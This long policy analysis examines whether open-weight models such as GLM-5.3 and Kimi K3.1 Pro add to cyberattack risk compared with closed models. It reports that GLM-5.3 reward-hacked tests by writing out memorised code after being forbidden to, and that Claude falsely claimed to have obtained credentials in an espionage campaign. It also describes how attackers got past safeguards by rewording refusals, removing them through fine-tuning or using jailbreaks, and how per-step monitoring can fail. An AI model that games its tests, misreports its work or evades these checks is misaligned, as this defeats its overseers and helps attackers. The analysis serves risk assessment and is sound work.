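Attackers using a closed model had to keep creating fake accounts, persuade the model to help, and accept that the company was logging everything. Even after a successful attack, those logs could reveal their methods and targets. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and thinks the risk helped limit attackers' use of agents. GLM-5.2 removes that risk. Saxe expects that fine-tuning it to accept any request will be trivial, and says a group could run it on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere".

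Weak attackers don't have eight H200 GPUs, so Saxe expects criminals to sell them access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. But these buyers would again depend on someone else's servers, which police can seize. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that has been disrupting criminal services since 2024. Some of those services came back within months, but the takedowns slowed criminals down and made them more suspicious of one another. A group that can afford its own hardware therefore gains more privacy than a beginner who rents.

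A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that attackers had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as widely as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The commenter suggested that large models are still hard to run, and that using a commercial host is risky because the host may be monitoring.

The Addis Ababa case suggests that the companies behind closed models were not monitoring their use very closely. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and insisted that he had permission. By Uren's account, he was identified from material he left on the server, not from either company's logs. If monitoring can miss someone this careless, escaping it helps attackers less than Saxe supposes. However, the closed models in that case date from late 2025, and safeguards have changed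 since. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques that usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models.

### Permanent release

AISI says that openly releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer of a closed model can respond when something goes wrong. For example, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch their models, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, while the developer of an open model can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

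A downloaded model can also become more dangerous after release. People can build better software for running it as an agent, or fine-tune it on hacking, which Saxe calls "gain-of-function fine-tuning". A developer's tests before release can therefore underestimate what attackers will eventually be able to do with the model.

A mistaken release is more serious when the model can't be recalled, but the harm it does could still shrink over time. If defenders use equally good models to find and fix the flaws that an old model can find, the old model becomes much less useful to attackers. It would stay dangerous longest to systems that nobody updates.

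### Which claims depend on open weights

Open-weight models would break with the trend only if they differed from older hacking tools and gave attackers something that closed models don't.

| Claim | New compared with older tools? | Specific to open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent supplies judgement and persistence | Yes | No. Closed agents had these abilities first |
| One model helps at many stages | Partly. Crime services covered many stages, but through separate sellers | No |
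| Private use avoids detection and bans | No. Anyone can run Metasploit privately | Yes |
| Nobody can undo the release | No. Nobody could recall Mirai's source code | Yes |

None of the four claims meets both conditions alone, so the case has to rest on their combination, which is a stronger argument than any one of them. Before capable open agents, an attacker could have a private tool that needed a skilled operator, or a skilled agent that someone else could monitor and switch off. An open-weight agent is skilled, private, and stays available.

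This argument can also be challenged in two ways. If weak attackers can get nearly as much help from closed models by lying to them, as the man in Addis Ababa did, then agents may well break the trend while open weights contribute little. And if open models still need an expert to operate them, the privacy they offer mainly helps people who could already hack.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and SaferAI concluded

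Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 gives malicious actors significantly more hacking ability because its safeguards are so weak, though they acknowledged that the model's abilities can also help defenders. Stronger safeguards, however, would mainly have protected Z.ai's own hosted service, since users can remove refusals from a downloaded copy.

OpenAI's warning came on August 17, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker would be able to do in the coming months. He added, linking to GLM-5.3's launch page, that an open-weight model due at the end of August seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But he thought AI might eventually favour defenders, because models can write more secure code and help prove mathematically that software is secure.

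In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, and that "capable mid-tier systems" already give them an advantage. This is a reason to worry about open models that trail the best closed ones. It also means each new release changes less, because attackers already had mid-tier open models before GLM-5.3 was released.

Henry Papadatos, who heads the French nonprofit SaferAI, thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly at all. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, while the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model without safeguards may be more dangerous than a stronger one with them. Clem Delangue,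 who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos considers that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

In these statements, Anthropic and OpenAI don't go as far as predicting a break with the trend. OpenAI uses the word "accelerate", and Anthropic's finding is about what is available to attackers, not how many attacks they carry out or how much damage they do.

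### Accepting the danger and giving up on containment

Uren accepts much of this account of the danger but rejects the idea that governments can keep dangerous models from bad actors, calling it "an unwinnable battle". Uren thinks policymakers should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Governments would then put less effort into demanding strong guardrails or banning exports of the best closed models, and more into securing public and private systems.

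Uren presents this as the thinking behind the Five Eyes agencies' call to action of June 22, 2026. The text, which the US National Security Agency published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is more limited. In it, the heads of six agencies warn business leaders that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and is shortening the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it. They expect the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

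The agencies tell organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for breaches. They also urge defenders to use AI themselves. They say these steps are not new but have become urgent. That fits an acceleration better than a break, because they expect familiar defences to still work if organisations adopt them in time. They never mention open weights or say that containment has failed, so their advice is compatible with still wanting controls on models.

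Saxe, who makes the fullest case for a break, also opposes trying to contain open models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 1, 2026), Saxe argues that American companies should release more open weights, because widespread reliance on Chinese models would be a greater risk than attackers' use of open models. Stopping the spread would also require the US and China to cooperate in a way they have not managed on other issues.

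In the same post, Saxe writes that "the sky is not falling" and that the huge discontinuity some people predicted has not appeared. The June post expected attackers to start automating in earnest later in the year, so the two posts don't contradict each other. One of Saxe's reasons for calm is that skilled, well-funded teams could already break into any organisation they chose. That reason doesn't address weak attackers, who are the concern in the case for a break.

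Containment has failed for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, since anyone can keep a copy, but it may still work for unreleased models. In his July article, Uren reported that the US government was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that the Chinese government was considering export limits on open-weight models. He suspected that the run of powerful open releases was ending. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (September 2026) argued that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

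### Who benefits from the warnings

Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to warn about open ones, which compete with them at lower prices. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI ended its account of the Hugging Face incident by promoting its products and its access programme for defenders. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had staged the incident. Fortune reported no evidence of that, and news reports suggested that the company's safety staff were alarmed. Brockman also recommended OpenAI's tools to defenders, though he told them there were plenty of competitors to consider.

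Companies that favour open models also have commercial interests. Z.ai sells subscriptions and paid access to its models, and its director of product, Zixuan Li, has said that openness is currently necessary to get people to use them. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Huang with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. It also includes a non-commercial argument for openness from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who says that open models help prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

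Some commentary also leans towards openness. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat, and ends by urging AI companies to keep releasing new models. Its evidence is a test in which Kimi K3, a different open model, never achieved the most severe kind of exploit. But the article also reports that GLM-5.3 was much better than K3 at building exploits.

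Z.ai's behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to protect closed models. In August it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Calling a model dangerous can also advertise it, and Z.ai published the model's hacking scores alongside the warning. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, gives the clearest statement of the risk that a release can't be undone. It also values open weights because they let organisations keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it.

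## How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Much of the evidence that AI agents can do an attacker's work comes from closed models. Closed models powered both the agents that helped the hacker in Addis Ababa and those that broke into Hugging Face. How soon people with open-weight models can do the same depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones in capability.

### Matching an open model to an older closed one

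To measure the lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earlier closed model whose score the open one matches, and count the months between the two releases. Scores rarely match exactly, so testers have to choose which date to count from. Suppose a closed model released on February 1 scores 40%, another released on April 1 scores 60%, and an open model released on August 1 scores 55%. The open model's lag is six months counting from the last closed model it beat, but four counting from the one it nearly matches. A straight line between the two closed scores reaches 55% in mid-March, which gives a lag of four and a half months.

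AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and closed models have led throughout. Its July 2026 comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

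GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap between them at 4.3 months. AISI matched the other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, but Import AI places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5, the lag would be about eight months, which is within the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open models released from January to September 2025.

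AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was already behind the best models at the time.

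AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months. The range reflects different results on different tests, not a margin of error around one number. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges for testing long attacks than it has short tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance.

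Which closed model scores highest depends on the benchmark. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at 21%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Mythos Preview 66% and GLM-5.2 39%.

### Kimi K3: partial progress and finished attacks

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights later that month. Before the weights came out, AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the best closed models.

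On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. These averages understate the gap because, as TechInformed explains, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The attack starts with reconnaissance and breaking into a website, then moves to stealing credentials, spreading through the network, tampering with the system that builds the company's software, and finally taking the data.

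Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and first gave it access to the network.

The difference was starker on ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the flaw's patch, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, much like an attacker working in the patch gap. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find an unknown flaw.

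Models earn credit for 16 milestones, which range from reaching the vulnerable code and making it crash, through reading and writing the program's memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

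*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks and became the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's CyScenarioBench challenges, which are attacks with many dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but had never finished a challenge. On Irregular's hardest suite, open-ended research into flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular thought the remaining gap came less from a lack of security knowledge than from trouble staying on course through a long operation and turning partial progress into a result.

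Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was much weaker at hacking. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that its training data might explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. If those outputs were mostly about general knowledge, programming and working as an agent, Kimi K3 would have learned less about exploits. This explanation is speculative and relies on an allegation, but hacking does seem to lag behind other skills in open models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, a smaller gap than it later estimated for hacking.

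### GLM-5.3 and the problem of memorised code

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai's scores, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), suggest that the training worked. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's result. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, just ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model released in June.

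Taken alone, the CyberGym score would mean the lag had disappeared. The ExploitBench score is close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which would mean a lag of about four months. Neither comparison is exact. Z.ai and CAISI ran ExploitBench separately, and CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 rose from 21% to 24% between two reports, so a difference of three points means little.

Z.ai also worked with university researchers and Chinese security companies to test the model on real software, and they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects. This is evidence of skill outside a benchmark, but experts were involved throughout, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model.

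Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own results later that month. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, the closed model that had caused alarm in April.

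GLM-5.3 was further behind in Irregular's tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. In those runs it started from one compromised application, reached internal services, controlled several machines at once, and wrote and repaired its own tools. This was the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

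The cheating happened in other tests, so it doesn't cast doubt on the three completed attacks. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model recalled from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, sometimes by supplying an early clue and sometimes by confirming what the model had already found. No rule forbade this, but in a further set of tests Irregular explicitly banned the model from writing out memorised code, and it repeatedly did so anyway. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected answer without doing what the exercise was meant to test.

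Memorised code helps a model find a planted flaw because it can compare the altered program with the original it remembers. It would help much less with a real undiscovered flaw, which is already in the original. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds undiscovered ones. The effect on the measured lag is less clear, because Pogorelec notes that Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too. The tests would understate the lag only if open models relied on memorised code more than closed models did.

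In October, Epoch AI estimated on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The estimate uses an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Epoch's estimate and Anthropic's finding could both be right, though they look inconsistent. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which left a wide gap between it and earlier closed models. An open model could score just below Mythos Preview and still have passed only those earlier models. Its lag would then depend on whether the tester counted from Mythos Preview or from the earlier models, as in the invented example.

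### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra

When AISI published the July results, it warned that they did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in the spring with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Five months later, an open model had repeated that jump on AISI's ranges.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and released it as open weights in November. The company said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new cyber ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on these ranges.

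*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Doing Life range as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods switched off and signed network traffic. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished two and reached step 19. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and can reach only a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished this version once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their averages were similar.

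When scores are this close, ten attempts are too few to show which model is better or by how much. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. AISI also did not test exploit building, where Kimi K3 had been weakest, so these results can't show whether Moonshot's restrictions worked there.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. The lag is a few weeks longer if measured to the release of the weights, which is the date that matters to someone who wants to run the model privately.

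Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. Its designers did not build in a route through it, and a security review found no known way in. But a week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The error somewhat inflates the score of 12 out of 12, but the gap between that and zero out of 12 is still large.

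Kimi K3.1 Pro's failures don't show how far behind it is. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded every time. Models can apparently go from failing every attempt to always succeeding in a generation or so, and a score of zero doesn't help predict when that will happen. The lag on this range can't be measured until an open model completes it. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the closed models of December 2026 at some point in 2027. That forecast assumes that the lag stays roughly as it was.

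### Why the estimates differ

The main comparisons give lags from about three to seven months:

| Open model | What the testers compared | Closed model or level matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Average progress on The Last Ones, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | First complete run of The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 3 months |
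| Kimi K3 | First CyScenarioBench success, Irregular | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Exploit tests by Anthropic, Abdullahi | Close to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new ranges, AISI | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4½ months |

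The two Kimi K3 rows measure the lag from the first success by any closed model, which is easy to date but doesn't show how reliably a model succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it succeeded far less often than the best closed models. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try a hundred networks, but an attacker who gets a single chance at a well-guarded target needs better odds.

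The gap also depends on the type of task. In the summer, open models were closer on short tasks than on long attacks, where an agent has to remember what it has learned and recover from failures. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only four and a half months behind on long attacks as well. The drop from seven months to four and a half may not be a trend, because the two results came from different companies' models tested on different ranges.

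When several models solve most of the tasks in a test, a stronger model has little room to score higher, which can make a lag look shorter than it is. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's tests that forecasting became unreliable. CyberGym may have a similar problem, since GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 both scored about 84%. But on Zero Energy, the newest closed models are far ahead of everything else tested.

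Testers also decide how many tokens a model may use. AISI allowed 100 million per run on The Last Ones and 200 million on the new ranges. A small budget penalises a model that would succeed slowly, but a larger one doesn't help a model that is stuck. AISI checked whether the budget affected its short-task results by running its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. The July study included no such check for its ranges.

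Test results also depend on scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again. AISI did not tune its scaffolding to the open models in July and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. Attackers can keep improving their scaffolding after a release, so the lag may be longer on launch day than a few months later. In December AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 with the same scaffolding and hacking tools, which makes the comparison fair but may not show the most either model can do.

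Estimating the lag involves so many choices that the difference between AISI's 4 to 7 months and Epoch's 6 to 7 doesn't suggest either is mistaken. Both estimates show open models reaching a given level of hacking skill within months of closed ones. They are less useful for judging whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's older estimate of 6 to 10 months supports the view that it is, but the evidence since July has been consistent with a lag that hardly changes.

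### What the lag means for attackers and defenders

The difference in skill between open and closed models can grow even if the lag stays the same. The Decoder describes two earlier AISI estimates of the doubling time for hacking ability: about eight months in November 2025, and later about 4.7 months. With a six-month lag, closed models would be ahead by a factor of 1.7 at the slower pace and 2.4 at the faster one.

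For a company defending its network, how far open models lag behind closed ones matters less than whether an open model can break in. The existence of a much stronger closed model doesn't make a small business with outdated software any safer. The models attackers can download may also improve greatly while the lag stays about the same. This happened between July and December, when the best open model went from stalling a third of the way through The Last Ones to sometimes completing an attack on a network with antivirus protection.

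The ranges leave out much that would make a real attack harder. No people or automated systems defend them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On the Doing Life ranges, the designers made sure that a successful attack was possible, and none of the networks included cloud services. A model that tries dozens of easily detected approaches can do well under these conditions but get caught quickly at a bank.

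These tests also leave out the help a human attacker might give. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 with nobody to advise it. An experienced hacker might have seen the problem, taken over for a few minutes and handed the work back, but a beginner probably couldn't have. The unaided score is therefore a better measure of what an unskilled attacker can do with a model than of what an expert can, and a small improvement in it could matter most to the least skilled attackers.

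AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure what the models could do, so their scores don't measure how much hacking help an ordinary user could get from the public versions.

A range result bears directly on only one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' model of expected harm, the chance of success, and only for the stages the range simulates. Ranges don't test whether an attacker can choose a victim who will pay, collect the ransom or avoid arrest. If Kimi K3.1 Pro let a ransomware crew attack ten companies in the time it once took to attack one, the harm could rise a great deal even if the crew's success rate didn't improve.

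## How much an open release adds to what attackers can already get

Test scores measure what a model can do, but the risk it adds also depends on what each attacker could do without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds without such models. A strong open model mostly saves those researchers time, but it adds much more for a beginner who could never have found the bugs alone. The newsletter mtslive makes a similar point about closed models in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*. It considers Mythos much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but expects a state with hundreds of expert hackers to gain far less from using Mythos instead of GLM-5.2.

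The baseline of older tools is also getting harder to define. Aisle, one company that says it can match Mythos on some tests, uses its own AI agents to do so. Since anyone can open an account to use a closed model, few attackers are now limited to the tools of 2020. For most attackers, the realistic alternatives to a new open model are a closed model or an earlier open one.

### Closed models as the alternative

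The most capable closed models are a poor baseline, because most attackers can't use them. The reporters Baptista and Chen explain that Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations have access to it. Everyone else gets Fable 5 with the safeguards.

How much an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 adds nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but it may add a great deal to what a criminal can get out of the public versions of closed models, depending on how well their safeguards work.

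Safeguards have failed in serious cases. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes attacks by a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

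The campaign shows that attackers could already use a closed model to carry out most of an intrusion. But Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer could have done any of this. The group was also well resourced, so the careless hacker in Addis Ababa is better evidence of what closed models offer weak attackers. Both cases involve models from 2025, and developers have since added safeguards.

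### Telling misuse from security work

Developers struggle to block much misuse because attackers' requests can look like everyone else's. A company testing its own network, for example, may need the same exploit as a criminal trying to break into it. The espionage group took advantage of this ambiguity.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that refusals can depend heavily on the stated purpose of a request. The model refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state such a purpose. This may explain why SaferAI, which used a different set of hacking tasks, saw no refusals from the same model. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only misuse through prompts, without changing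 the model's weights to remove the refusals.

Training a model to be good only at defence is difficult because the harmful and useful skills in hacking are so closely intertwined. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports some success in removing knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the training data, but leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking.

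Most people who ask a closed model for help with exploits are honest, so the filters on its service can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 such requests come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would stop 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. A stricter filter would catch a few more attackers but turn away many more defenders.

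Hugging Face was one of those defenders. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. This lets them judge each customer once instead of guessing the purpose of every request. Anthropic has also published a list of which harms the filters on the public version of Fable 5 are and aren't designed to prevent.

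### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic has compared the safeguards of open and closed models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's and had probably already prepared Claude for well-known techniques, so an independent test would be more convincing. SaferAI did find a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7.

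Other closed models seem easier to misuse. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. Since attackers can choose between services, the baseline is the most useful model they can get help from, which may not be the best-protected one. If they can get the help they need from Grok or Gemini, Claude's refusals don't make GLM-5.3 any more valuable to them. But the number of jailbreaks doesn't show how much each one helps an attacker, or how long an attacker can use it before the company bans the account.

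mtslive argues that getting a closed model to answer one forbidden question is much easier than getting it to carry out a 32-step attack without anyone noticing. Simple arithmetic supports this. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of stopping each step, a single request gets through 95% of the time, but a 32-step attack gets through only 19% of the time. If the chance is only 0.1% per step, 97% of such attacks get through. The companies' monitoring of the man in Addis Ababa looks closer to the second case, with ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions, none of which stopped him.

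The severity of a jailbreak therefore matters as well as its existence, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating severity with its partners in Project Glasswing. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a US government demand, though it disputed the government's account of how serious a jailbreak was. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that about two weeks later the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

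In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the developer of a closed model could "in theory" block access if people misused it. Anthropic's withdrawal showed that a developer can do this in practice, and quickly. But Z.ai published GLM-5.2 during the same two weeks, and nobody could have withdrawn it. An attacker who lost access to Claude in June could download a somewhat weaker replacement within days.

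### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with closed models and rival open ones. Eric Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a skilled and determined attacker could do with the weights, which they couldn't learn from testing the model as shipped. So they trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. For hacking, the model worked as an agent that could write and run code, and it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

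Even after this training, gpt-oss was worse at hacking than o3. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the capability level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The study also found that gpt-oss didn't substantially advance what open models could do, apart from the slight possible gain in biology. The researchers said these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

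The comparison with o3 supports an argument about the absolute level of danger, which is that if even o3 wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, a weaker model wouldn't be either, whoever had it. It does not show that gpt-oss added nothing to what attackers could get from closed models, because people could use o3 only with its safeguards on, while the modified gpt-oss had none. The comparison with rival open models supports only the relative claim that attackers could already get something similar.

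Developers of the best open models can no longer argue that their models are too weak at hacking to matter. Earlier open models could do little hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes complete an attack on a simulated company network with antivirus protection. A developer whose model is only slightly better at hacking than existing open models can still argue that releasing it adds little to what attackers already have.

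Casper and colleagues show why the permanence of an open release matters by comparing gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

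### Small additions and a large total

A weakness of the relative argument is that every developer can correctly say its release adds little to what is already available, even if open releases together add a great deal.

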